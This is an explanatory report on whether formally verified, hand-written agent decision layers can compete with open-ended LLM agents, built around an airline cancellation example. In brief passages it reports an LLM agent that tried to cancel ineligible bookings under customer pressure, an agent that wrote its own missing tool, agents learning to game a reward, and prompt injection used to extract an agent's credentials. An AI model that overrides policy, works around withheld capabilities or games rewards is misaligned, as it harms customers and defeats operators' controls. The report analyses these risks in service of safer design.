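# Whether verifiable hand-written decision layers can stay competitive with open-ended learned agents

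## What is a verified, hand-written decision layer, and what does its proof cover?

Software agents are programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each step. Some answer customers, and others steer drones or satellites. Engineers build the part that decides what to do next in two ways. They can write an authored decision layer, a set of rules or plans fixed in advance, so that a reader can trace every choice to a written rule or plan. Or they can build an open-ended agent, in which a learned system works out its own sequence of steps. Today that system is usually a large language model (a neural network trained on text) with access to tools such as a database.

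A major advantage of a hand-written decision layer is that a computer can check it exhaustively against a written requirement, which engineers call formal verification. Open-ended agents can attempt requests that nobody planned for, and the language models behind them have improved so quickly that engineers now have to ask whether hand-written layers can compete at all. The answer depends a good deal on how much a proof about such a layer is worth, and a proof covers less than the word "verified" suggests.

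Take, for example, the airline customer-service assistant in τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests language-model agents in conversations with simulated customers. The assistant can look up, change and cancel bookings, but it must never cancel an ineligible one. According to *EDGEGEN* (2026), a paper on generating difficult test cases for such agents, it must refuse to cancel unless at least one of these conditions is met: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the customer has a business-class ticket, the customer has insurance, or the airline cancelled a flight.

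### The same assistant, built twice

The best-known way to write a hand-written decision layer is as a BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. In a program, a belief is a stored piece of data, which may be incomplete or false. A desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal the program is actively pursuing through a plan it has committed to. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a programmer supplies the plans before the program runs and the agent then selects among them. This set of plans is called the plan library.

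A plan has three parts: the event or goal it responds to, a context condition that must hold before the agent may use it, and a body of steps. Here is a small library of plans for the airline, in the notation that *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) uses for a toy agent that shops for food. R stands for a reservation.

```
Goal(settle(R)) : Belief(read(R)), Belief(eligible(R))
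    <- Action(cancel(R)).

Goal(settle(R)) : Belief(read(R)), Belief(not eligible(R))
    <- Action(refuse(R)).

Goal(settle(R)) : Belief(not read(R))
    <- Action(look_up(R)), Goal(settle(R)).
```

The top plan cancels R if the goal is to settle a cancellation request for R and the agent believes that it has read the record and that R is eligible. The bottom plan covers the start of a conversation, before the agent has read anything. Looking up the record gives the agent four yes-or-no beliefs, one for each ground in the airline's rule, and a separate line of code derives `eligible(R)` if at least one of them is true. Suppose also that the agent discards the belief `read(R)` when a request closes, so that every new request requires a new look-up.

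When a request arrives, the agent collects the plans that respond to it, discards those whose context conditions are false, picks one of the rest and runs its steps. If a step fails, most BDI platforms try another applicable plan before giving up. The agent does nothing beyond this, so it can't handle a request unless someone has written a plan for it.

An open-ended agent instead receives the rules as text. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how such agents cope with emotional customers, reproduces the airline's policy word for word and supplies it to the language model as a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the customer's first message. The policy warns that the booking tool does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must check them itself. No code blocks an ineligible cancellation, and the model's next step depends on both the written rule and the customer's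 pleading.

That matters because customers press for exceptions. The test scenarios in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) include a customer who booked by accident, which is not a valid ground for cancelling, and who then calls the accident a "change of plans". Another keeps asking for an exception to attend a social event. Insistence does not affect the authored agent because it is not one of the agent's inputs. A language model may also refuse, but it does not always. When *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) placed a fixed check in front of the τ²-bench booking tool, the check refused 14 ineligible cancellations that the model had tried to make.

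### How a model checker tests the plans

The requirement on the authored agent is: whenever the agent cancels, it believes the booking is eligible. Engineers write this as

$$\Box\,(A\,\text{cancel}(R) \Rightarrow B\,\text{eligible}(R))$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment", $A$ means "the agent's last action was" and $B$ means "the agent believes". Such a formula is a specification. The definition of $A$ hides a small trap. If the beliefs could change by themselves after the cancellation, the formula would turn false a moment later even though the agent had done nothing wrong. In the little library above they change only at a look-up, which is itself an action, so the trap stays shut. Formal specification is full of details like this.

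Model checking automatically explores every state a program can reach to see whether a property always holds. Fisher and colleagues apply it to the agent's code rather than to a simplified model of it. The procedure for the airline is roughly as follows.

1. The engineer lists everything that can come in from outside. Here that is a request and the four yes-or-no facts in the record.
2. The engineer replaces the outside world with a stub that supplies those facts at random. The stub contains no assumption about which combinations are likely or sensible, and this is what Fisher and colleagues mean by an unrestricted environment.
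3. The checker runs the agent. At each random choice it notes the alternatives, follows one, and later backs up to follow the others. Four yes-or-no facts give $2^4 = 16$ possible records, so each look-up splits the search into 16 branches.
4. Alongside the agent runs a small automaton that watches for the opposite of the requirement, that is, for a moment at which the agent has just cancelled without believing the booking eligible.
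5. If the automaton ever finds such a moment, the checker stops and prints the sequence of events that led there. If the checker runs out of new states first, the requirement holds on every possible run of the agent against the stub.

In the small library, 15 of the 16 records lead to a cancellation and one leads to a refusal, and the requirement holds. A person could see that by reading the three plans. The checker is more useful when a new plan introduces an error that is harder to spot. Suppose a colleague adds a plan for customers who want to travel on another date. Its context condition is that the new flight has seats, and its body cancels the old booking and makes a new one. The plan looks harmless when read alone, but the checker would find the run in which the record shows none of the four grounds, the new flight has seats, and the agent cancels anyway.

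Real errors are often of this kind. Louise Dennis, in a later paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle with two plans, one to stop at an obstacle and one to follow a path. If the programmer ranks the plans badly, the vehicle goes wrong in only one of the four possible cases. When both an obstacle and a path are present, it drives on. She says the errors the method catches are typically mistakes about what should happen when several things occur together. Fisher and colleagues found similar errors in a satellite controller. Their failed attempts to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path exposed several bugs, including one in which a badly timed message made the satellite try to move to two places at once.

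### What the proof leaves open

The requirement refers to what the agent believes, so the proof shows that the agent never cancels a booking it believes to be ineligible, though it doesn't guarantee that the bookings it cancels are eligible. In their tutorial slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis likewise verify what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, but not its effect on the world.

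The agent's belief can be false for ordinary reasons. Someone may have entered the wrong cabin class in the record, or the 24-hour window may have closed between the look-up and the cancellation. The ground for cancelling may also depend on something no database holds. For example, insurance may cover only some reasons for cancelling, and the only evidence of the reason is what the customer says. If the belief is false in any of these ways, the agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, but the theorem still holds.

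Fisher and colleagues defend this limit with two arguments. The practical one is that nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will bring about, whereas the agent's own choices form a finite set that a computer can search. The other is an analogy with people, whose conduct we call safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest choice open to them, even if that information turns out to be wrong. They give the example of a rescue robot that leaves an area after its sensors missed a survivor under the rubble, and they consider its decision correct. They want to rule out agents that knowingly pick a bad option, and they write this requirement as $B(\varphi \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{bad}) \Rightarrow \Box\,\neg I\varphi$. This means that if the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ eventually leads to something bad,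 it never intends $\varphi$.

The practical argument seems right, but the analogy is less satisfying because it addresses only who is to blame when the agent cancels the wrong booking. An airline also wants to know how often this will happen. That requires a further premise, that any booking the agent believes to be eligible is eligible. Together with the proved requirement, this premise implies that the agent cancels only eligible bookings. Fisher and colleagues' method allows for such premises. After checking the agent in the unrestricted environment, the engineer adds separately established facts about the surroundings and derives properties of the larger system from both. The engineer must repeat the check if the agent changes, but not if only the knowledge of the environment improves.

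The premise is much harder to establish for some jobs than for others. For the rescue robot, it means showing that a sensor detects people through concrete. For the airline, it depends mostly on the accuracy of a few database fields that the airline controls, and rereading the record just before cancelling would leave almost no time for it to go out of date. Verified decisions are much better suited to office software of this kind than to the robots for which researchers developed the method.

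A program can check some premises while the agent is working. Dennis describes monitors that compare incoming events with the assumptions made during verification. In one experiment, her group removed a cruise control's ability to override an unsafe driver. The altered program met its requirement only on the assumption that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. In a motorway simulation where the driver could act freely, the monitor raised a warning. The paper leaves open what the car should do after the warning. Such a monitor checks only the inputs, so it would miss a record that is wrong but plausible, though it could flag one that shows the airline cancelling a flight the passenger has already taken.

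The specification itself may also be incomplete. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system matches its written requirements, from validation, which is checking whether it meets people's actual needs. The airline example has a gap between the two. The policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* lets the agent cancel a trip only as a whole, and only if the customer hasn't flown any of it. The four-ground definition of `eligible` omits these conditions, so an agent can pass the check above and still cancel the return half of a trip the customer has already started.

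Writing rules formally does at least expose some of their defects. Fisher and colleagues translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air for an unmanned aircraft. One requires a turn to the right when two aircraft approach head-on, and another requires turns to the left near an aerodrome. The two rules conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. Human pilots can resolve this themselves, but a formal version has to state which rule takes precedence.

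An agent that refuses every request also satisfies the requirement. To exclude such an agent, the engineer must prove a second property, for instance that the agent will eventually cancel a booking if it has the goal of settling the request and believes the booking is eligible. Proving this kind of property gives some assurance that the agent is useful, but only for requests that someone thought to write a plan for.

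### Why provable layers stay small

So far the library has three plans. A real library would need to cover upgrades, baggage, compensation, name changes and so on, and plans call other plans. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) treats the resulting structure, the goal-plan tree, as a standard abstraction of BDI platforms. Each goal in the tree has several plans beneath it, any one of which can achieve it, and each plan has several sub-goals that must all be achieved.

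Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the routes through such trees. Suppose every goal has $j$ usable plans and every plan above the bottom layer has $k$ sub-goals, and ignore failures for the moment. Let $n(d)$ be the number of different ways to achieve a goal with $d$ layers of goals, counting its own. The agent picks one of $j$ plans, which multiplies the count by $j$. It must then achieve all $k$ sub-goals, each in any of $n(d-1)$ ways, which gives $n(d-1)$ multiplied by itself $k$ times. So

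$$n(0) = 1, \qquad n(d) = j \cdot n(d-1)^k.$$

With three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan, $n(1) = 3 \cdot 1^3 = 3$, $n(2) = 3 \cdot 3^3 = 81$, and $n(3) = 3 \cdot 81^3 = 1{,}594{,}323$. A tree with three layers of goals is fairly small, with 91 goals and 273 plans, and a single successful run through it takes 25 actions.

Failure handling greatly increases the number of possible routes. Without it, a goal at the bottom of the tree with three one-step plans has three successful routes. If the agent may try another plan after a failure, there are six more routes on which one plan fails and another works, and six on which two fail and the last one works, making 15. The growth compounds with each layer of the tree. The table applies Winikoff and Cranefield's formulae to the same tree, with one action before, between and after the sub-goals of each plan.

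| Layers of goals | Successful routes, no failure handling | Successful routes, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 81 | about 5.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | about 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

Many of those routes require an implausible number of actions to fail. But when Winikoff and Cranefield kept only routes on which at most a tenth of the actions fail, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful ones remained. The program's size alone doesn't explain the number of routes either. An ordinary program with as many statements as the three-layer tree has actions can have at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ paths, and typical programs have far fewer.

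The two authors admit that the perfectly regular tree is unrealistic, so they also analysed a business-process agent built at the carmaker Daimler, whose published diagram shows 57 goals. Without failure handling, the agent has 294,912 successful routes. With failure handling, it has between 10¹¹ and 10²¹, depending on how many actions each of the lowest plans is assumed to contain. Daimler's developers had themselves said that one of their big challenges was writing context conditions that were correct in every test scenario.

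Testing every route is hopeless, but that is a strict standard, and exercising every branch at least once would take fewer runs. The extra routes also help the agent recover when actions fail. If each action fails 5% of the time, the three-layer agent fails at its overall goal 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that keeping the trees shallow and sparse, or switching failure handling off, throws away the flexibility and robustness for which people choose BDI agents. Making an authored layer easy to test in these ways therefore weakens the qualities it needs to compete.

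Model checking avoids part of this problem because it explores states rather than routes. In the airline example, ten requests in a row allow 16¹⁰ sequences of records, about a trillion, but each request returns the agent to one of a handful of situations that the checker has already examined and can skip. The number of states also grows quickly, though. Each additional yes-or-no belief that varies independently can double it, so four such beliefs give 16 combinations and twenty give over a million, not counting the different points the agent may have reached in its plans.

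Dennis gives timings for the cruise control, which, like the airline assistant, has only four yes-or-no inputs. The check of one property in the unrestricted environment explored 4,906 states and took 32 minutes 17 seconds. When she added the assumptions that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, the check explored 1,677 states and took 8 minutes 22 seconds. Adding assumptions made the check faster, but each one may turn out to be false on the road.

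Checking is slow partly because the tool executes the agent's real code inside a modified Java virtual machine, which itself runs on top of an ordinary one. Fisher and Dennis contrast the minutes and hours it takes with the seconds that checkers need when they work on a simplified model. Their aircraft agent, which taxis, takes off, avoids other traffic and lands, has 36 plans, and they call it relatively straightforward. Winikoff and Cranefield judged in 2014 that model checking of agent programs was still limited to quite small systems. Computers are faster now, but each added belief can double the work, so the extra speed makes room for only a few more beliefs.

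### Three jobs for an authored layer

Engineers have responded by varying how much of the agent they write by hand. A hand-written layer can make all the decisions, set the order of steps around learned parts, or only guard certain actions.

In a BDI agent, the hand-written layer has full control, because every action the agent takes comes from a plan in its library. The agent may still use learned components. Dennis describes a hand-written agent that coordinates image classifiers, route planners and other modules, which supply it with information or carry out its commands. A language model could similarly serve the airline by turning the customer's message into a goal and a reservation number. The proof then covers every choice the agent makes, given the information it receives from the learned parts. But somebody must write a plan for everything the airline wants the assistant to do.

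In a workflow, the developer fixes the sequence of steps and calls a language model inside some of them. For the airline, the model might extract the reservation number and the reason for cancelling, ordinary code would fetch the record and test the four grounds, and the model would write the reply. A proof can cover the order of the steps and the branch where the code cancels or refuses, but not whether the model's reply is polite or even accurate. Much like the BDI agent, the workflow can't help customers whose requests don't fit its sequence, although the conversation will probably read better.

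A gate allows or rejects an action the open-ended agent has chosen, just before the action runs. In an example from this domain in *LedgerAgent* (2026), the model proposes to cancel an uninsured basic-economy booking made more than 24 hours ago, and the gate checks the reservation's fields and blocks the call before it reaches the database. The agent's envelope is the set of actions and states that the gates permit. Within it, the agent can take any action, including unhelpful or silly ones.

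The airline's requirement can be proved for all three designs. In each, fixed code tests the four grounds before any cancellation goes through, and the result depends on the accuracy of the record that the code reads. (For a gate, "belief" means the fields it has read.) The designs differ in how much else the proof covers and how much else somebody has to write. To verify the gate, an engineer must check 16 cases and whether the agent can reach the booking system some other way. To verify full control, the engineer must check the whole plan library. A claim that verified layers can keep up with learned agents could easily be true of gates and false of full control, so it matters which design the claim is about.

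### What it means to keep up

In this report, a system is "competitive" if it is good enough on task success, breadth, cost and losses avoided that users choose it over its rivals. The definition includes several measures because a system can lead on one and trail badly on another.

Task success is the share of attempted tasks that the system completes correctly. Breadth is the range of requests it can attempt. It needs separate treatment because a test made up only of foreseen requests will make an authored layer look better than it is. Cost includes the fees for running a language model, the time customers spend waiting, and the labour of writing plans and proving things about them. Dennis and Fisher describe this labour as difficult and time-consuming, even though they have reason to recommend the practice.

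Losses avoided are the harms that wrongful actions would have caused, minus the harm safeguards do when they reject an acceptable action (a false block). Success rates alone can hide these losses because they count failing to find a booking the same as canceling the wrong one, even though only the wrong cancellation strands a passenger. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* therefore reports the rate of wrongful actions separately from the success rate.

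Some invented figures show how the measures trade off. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, an open-ended agent completes 800 and wrongly cancels 10 bookings, while an authored agent completes 650 and wrongly cancels none. Running costs are equal, and each completed request saves the airline $4 of staff time. The open-ended agent's 150 extra completions are then worth $600, so the two systems break even when a wrongful cancellation costs $60. If refunds, rebooking and lost goodwill bring that cost to $300, the authored agent is ahead by $2,400. If the airline can reverse the mistake for $20, the authored agent is behind by $400. A gate is meant to keep most of the 800 completions while preventing the 10 wrongful cancellations. Its success depends mainly on how often it blocks correct actions and on what the agent does after a refusal.

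## Does more computing power make hand-written decision rules obsolete?

The airline figures cover only one point in time. Next year's language model may complete 900 of the 1,000 requests instead of 800, while the authored agent stays at 650 until somebody writes more plans. If this continues long enough, the authored agent seems bound to lose.

The best-known argument that more computing power will make hand-written decision rules obsolete comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and reasoned roughly as follows.

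1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available.
2. Building human knowledge of a task into a program helps in the short term, but the gains level off.
3. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a program from data or experience) keep improving as they receive more computation.
4. In practice the approaches compete. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from using extra computation well.

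Search and learning therefore eventually overtake programs built on human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because researchers were fondest of the ideas that are overtaken.

The timescale explains why sensible people keep making what Sutton considers a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computation halves every two years. At the end of a three-year project, the same money buys $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ times as much computation as at the start, and good domain knowledge can easily be worth more than that. Over twenty years the factor is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, which is much harder for hand-written insight to match.

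Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves to estimate who was winning. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

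Sutton champions the winning methods, and he chose these historical cases without counting the fields in which built-in knowledge held up. His cases show that the pattern has occurred in prominent fields, but not how common it is. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he later called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and added that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

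The four contests he cites also measured only skill. A speech recogniser won by making fewer errors on average, and nobody required a chess program to prove beforehand that it would never lose its queen by mistake. A proof about a hand-written decision layer would have earned no credit in any of them.

### The argument applied to language-model agents

Developers who build on language models have applied the argument to the scaffold, the code around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and control flow. In this version, the growing resource is the model's ability, and the human knowledge is the code developers write to work around the current model's weaknesses. The engineer Lance Martin takes his version from a talk by Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises adding the structure that today's computation and data require, then removing it later because it will hold back further improvement.

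Martin learned this from his own program, open-deep-research, which researches a question on the web and writes a report. In 2023 he had found that language models called tools unreliably and could take in only a little text at a time. So the version he released in late 2024 was a workflow in which the models didn't call tools. One call to a model turned the user's request into a list of report sections, workers researched and wrote all the sections in parallel, and the program joined the results.

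Within months this design was limiting the program. Models had become better at calling tools, and a shared standard had made many new tools available, but the workflow could use none of them. It also divided every request into sections, even when that was a poor way to research the question. The reports were sometimes disjointed because each worker wrote without seeing the others' work.

Martin replaced the workflow with several agents that planned their own research, but he still had each agent write its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. He then moved all the writing to one final step, and the new system scored 43.5 on a public benchmark for research agents, placing it in the top ten. He gives no score for the original workflow, so we can't tell how much the change helped. The final fix also imposed structure, since it made the system finish its research before writing,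 so his experience supports re-examining old structure more clearly than removing all structure.

A cleaner example appears in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which Martin wrote after joining that company. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could hold. Engineers therefore added code that cleared the text from time to time. When they ran the same scaffold with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had gone and the extra code was dead weight. Only the model had changed, so the cause is fairly clear. (Anthropic sells these models, and it benefits when developers leave more of the work to them.)

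Some vendors go much further. Gregor Zunic is the chief technology officer of Browser Use, which sells software for agents that operate web browsers. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* (2026), he describes planning modules and verification layers as constraints that prevent a model from using what it learned in training, and writes that current models "don't need your guardrails." Three months later, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, he argued that even ready-made functions for clicking and typing hinder the model. His evidence is a handful of anecdotes. In one, the developers had forgotten to supply a function for uploading files, and the agent wrote it during a task.

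That anecdote should worry anyone who restricts an agent by leaving out a tool, because an agent that can replace a tool its developers forgot can also replace one they withheld on purpose. A real limit has to sit somewhere the agent can't edit. Zunic's recommendation is milder than his slogan. He wants developers to start with every capability and then restrict the agent. In November 2025, his company, Browser Use, named reliability as the biggest obstacle to wider use of browser agents. Paul Klein IV, founder of the rival vendor Browserbase, makes the opposite pitch in AI Engineer's *Bringing agents onto the world wide web* (2026). He argues that reliable browser agents need other things besides capable models, including reusable knowledge about particular websites.

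Developers without a browser product to sell disagree too. Raykar, in *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* (2025), accepts the argument for planning and search. He notes that the standing instructions in OpenAI's coding tool shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 when a new model arrived. But he doesn't expect better training to handle retries, reliable execution or good interface design. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, thinks most of the gap between what today's models can do and what users see them do comes from the scaffold. He recommends turning each mistake into a permanent rule. For instance, if an agent submits a code change with a disabled test, he adds an automatic check for disabled tests in later changes.

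### Would freedom to act win anyway?

Sutton's argument concerns how people build systems. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that freedom to act is itself an advantage. It responds to a safety proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give people information and leave them to approve and carry out every action. Gwern thinks systems that act for themselves will beat such tools commercially and will also become more intelligent.

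The commercial argument is partly about speed. If people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a decision takes, faster software can speed up the decision by a factor of at most $1/h$. With $h = 0.5$, a trading program with a human overseer can never become more than twice as fast. The overseer may also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

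On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system free to act can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions that had never appeared in human games. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to give advice, so it can match any tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does.

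Gwern was writing about human approval, so his argument should be applied to hand-written layers with care. His point about speed barely applies to a gate, which can read four fields in a booking record in far less time than a language model needs to write a sentence. If anything, the need for speed favours putting limits into code, because a person can't step in quickly enough. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose losses mounted while people tried to work out what had gone wrong.

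The argument about intelligence is a greater threat to an agent that a plan library controls completely. An open-ended agent could in principle follow the authored plans whenever they are best and improvise otherwise. Gwern's condition is that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. For the airline, gathering such data by trial and error means wrongly cancelling some real customers' bookings, unless it has a simulation good enough to replace them. The proof also compares only the systems' performance, not whether anyone can show, before any customer calls, that the agent will never take a certain action.

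Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Hand-written limits could therefore survive where mistakes do serious damage, but restrictions that only make an agent slower are unlikely to.

### Where the human design went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that the learned systems Sutton praises are full of human design. People design image-recognising networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. They also choose the network, training procedure and training data, and write the labels the network learns to reproduce. Brooks calls it sleight of hand to say that these systems succeed without human knowledge, and he wants to count the total cost of a solution, including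 the electricity.

He also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Progress since then has depended heavily on spending more. A 2026 Econlib essay on Sutton's argument compares the investment in AI with the Manhattan Project. So models can keep improving even if Sutton's first premise weakens, but only while investors keep paying.

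Brooks is right about the hidden design, and Sutton's essay itself allows that modern vision networks have some structure built in. But this is only weak support for hand-written decision layers, because an engineer who chooses training examples adds knowledge to the system without producing a rule that anyone can read or a model checker can test. The airline would still have no statement of when its agent cancels. A reader's comment under Brooks's post is closer to what an authored layer needs. It suggests encoding knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. A good gate does this, and it fails whenever it blocks a correct action.

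Sutton later raised a similar doubt about language models. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform better and scale further. If they do, language models will be another case of computation outperforming human knowledge. Patel summarized this view more bluntly, saying Sutton thinks language models are "a dead end". When Patel suggested that a language model might be a good starting point for learning from experience, Sutton answered that people could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that in practice this had always turned out badly.

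Sutton's criticism of language models also counts against hand-written rules. If a model trained on human text contains too much human knowledge to win in the long run, a plan library contains even more. Sutton also says the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, including what its particular clients like. This is an even bigger problem for an agent limited to its plan library.

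Patel also asked a question that is more promising for hand-written rules, which was whether hand-crafted solutions might become worthwhile again once there are AI researchers whose numbers grow with computation. Sutton was sceptical, pointing out that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge altogether. But built-in knowledge levels off partly because people have limited time to write it. If language models can write good plans cheaply, a plan library will grow with computation too.

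### Can a company train an agent on results alone?

In mid-2025 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, extended the argument from laboratories to offices. *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, begins with employees assigned to map how their company really worked. They found duplicated effort, semi-official ways of getting things done, and whole processes whose output nobody used. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through the map. Conventional automation requires someone to sort out this mess first, and so does a plan library, because its author must know what is supposed to happen.

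Mollick asks whether that step is necessary. A company could perhaps describe what a good sales report looks like, train an agent to produce one, and let it work out how to do so despite the confusion. He asked two agents for the same chart of human and computer chess ratings. Manus, which has hundreds of lines of hand-written instructions, began with a to-do list, as those instructions required. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on the quality of final results, followed no script. It found more credible sources, and when Mollick asked for a spreadsheet version, its file worked while the one from Manus had errors.

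One request isn't enough to show which product was better, and Mollick says he doesn't know. He expects the agent trained on results to improve faster, since it needs only more chips and examples. But Manus is a language model with elaborate instructions, so the comparison didn't test a hand-written decision layer of the kind a model checker can verify. Mollick leaves open whether companies will resemble chess or something messier.

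Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), replies that most organisations can't say clearly what a good result is. Victory in chess is unambiguous and a transcript can be checked against the speech, but companies argue about their targets, and employees learn to game them. Critics made a similar point in 2019. One, quoted in *A Turing Award for deep learning*, Dynamically Typed's round-up of early replies to Sutton, accepts the lesson for vision and speech, where the measured score matches the real goal, but not for vaguer goals.

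If the airline rewards its agent for satisfied customers, the agent is likely to learn to cancel ineligible bookings, because that pleases the customers who ask for it. If it rewards the agent for money saved, the agent may learn to refuse customers who are entitled to cancel. The airline can correct both problems by making the reward depend on whether each cancellation was allowed, but then somebody must write the four grounds for cancelling into the program that computes the reward, or into the instructions for whoever grades the conversations. Training on results therefore moves the written rule from the agent to the scoring, where it influences the agent's behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rule.

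Breunig's other example is less convincing. The chess program Stockfish combines an efficient search with a small neural network and beats Leela, whose network is hundreds of times larger. He takes this as a win for human-crafted design over sheer computation. Yet search is one of Sutton's two general methods, and the Stockfish team used the network to replace the hand-written evaluation of positions, which by Breunig's own account had been limiting the program. The example does show that a carefully engineered combination can beat the bigger learned system while using less computing power.

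### Know-how and norms

Many of these disagreements conflate two kinds of hand-written rule. Some rules record know-how, meaning a belief about which steps will get a task done, such as Martin's rule that workers should write their sections in parallel. Others are norms, meaning decisions about what the agent may do, made by someone entitled to make them. An example is the airline's rule that any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking.

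Disjointed reports were evidence against Martin's rule, and a system with more data or a better model could have discovered the problem without him. The airline's 24-hour rule is different because the airline decides what it is. Data about past bookings might show that 31 hours would be more profitable, but the rule remains 24 hours until the airline changes it. An agent that learned the rule from old conversations would also learn from the exceptions that tired employees had made.

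Chess has the same division. Leela learned by playing and started, in a description Breunig quotes, with no chess knowledge "other than the basic rules of the game". Computation made centuries of advice about good moves unnecessary, but it didn't change the rules. A program that watched enough games could learn to predict which moves are legal, but it couldn't find a more correct answer than the official rules, because the people who run chess decide what is legal. Sutton makes a similar distinction when he calls the reward function arbitrary. The reward is winning for a chess player and may be nuts for a squirrel, and each learns how to get it.

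Real scaffolds mix the two, and some rules are a bit of both.

| Hand-written rule | What could show it to be wrong | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Write all report sections in parallel | Disjointed reports | Makes the rule unnecessary |
| Clear the agent's text before it reaches its limit | The model finishes long tasks without it | Makes the rule unnecessary |
| Look up the booking before deciding | Equally good decisions by another route | May do it without being told |
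| Ask the customer to confirm before cancelling | Partly evidence (few misunderstandings), partly a decision about customers' rights | Weakens one reason for the rule and leaves the other |
| Cancel for any reason within 24 hours of booking | Nothing the agent observes | May apply the rule more reliably, but can't revise it |

A plan library that controls the whole agent consists mostly of know-how, such as which record to fetch first and what to try when a step fails. Sutton's argument applies to nearly all of that. It applies to a workflow in much the same way, because the fixed order of steps is a guess about how best to do the job. But a gate that tests the four grounds consists almost entirely of a norm, which the airline has no reason to drop when models improve.

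Anthropic's advice to developers follows this line fairly closely, even though the company urges them to keep removing structure. *Agent Harness Design* warns that the model may not have information about an application's security boundary. It recommends separate tools for actions that need such a boundary, so that code can inspect and block them, and suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse.

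Some safeguards do go out of date, however, because they rely on assumptions about the model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that runs the code it writes in the same place as the passwords and access tokens for other services. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read could get it to hand these over. The engineers kept the tokens where the agent's code can't reach them, rather than relying on the obvious remedy of narrowing the tokens' permissions. They point out that narrow permissions assume limits on what the model can do with a restricted token, and models keep getting smarter. An outdated assumption of this kind leaves the agent unguarded, which is worse than the slowdown caused by outdated know-how about planning.

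### Could a model apply the rules better than code?

An airline's right to make the refund rule doesn't determine whether code or a language model should apply it. Legislatures can't foresee every case, so they leave judges to interpret the laws they make. Similarly, a language model might become better at following the airline's policy than any code the airline writes.

A language model could already do better than a hand-written check in one case. The four-ground check would let an agent cancel the rest of a partly flown trip, which the airline's full policy forbids. A language model with the whole policy in its instructions might refuse the cancellation. Models can also check conditions that no database field records, such as whether the insurance covers cancellation for a customer's illness.

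Anthropic has tried using a second model in its coding agent, Claude Code, to assess whether each command is safe before the first model runs it. According to Anthropic, this can reduce the need for separately coded tools, but developers should use it only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work. The company still sees a place for dedicated tools for some high-stakes actions.

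The case for the model is strongest when the written rule differs from what its owner meant. The rule keeps making the same mistakes until someone edits the code, whereas the model's error rate may fall with every new version and could eventually drop below the rule's. But a mistake in the rule is easy to fix once someone has found it. An engineer adds the condition about flown trips and checks the rule again, and that mistake is gone for every customer. Correcting a model's instructions makes the same mistake less likely but doesn't show that it can't recur.

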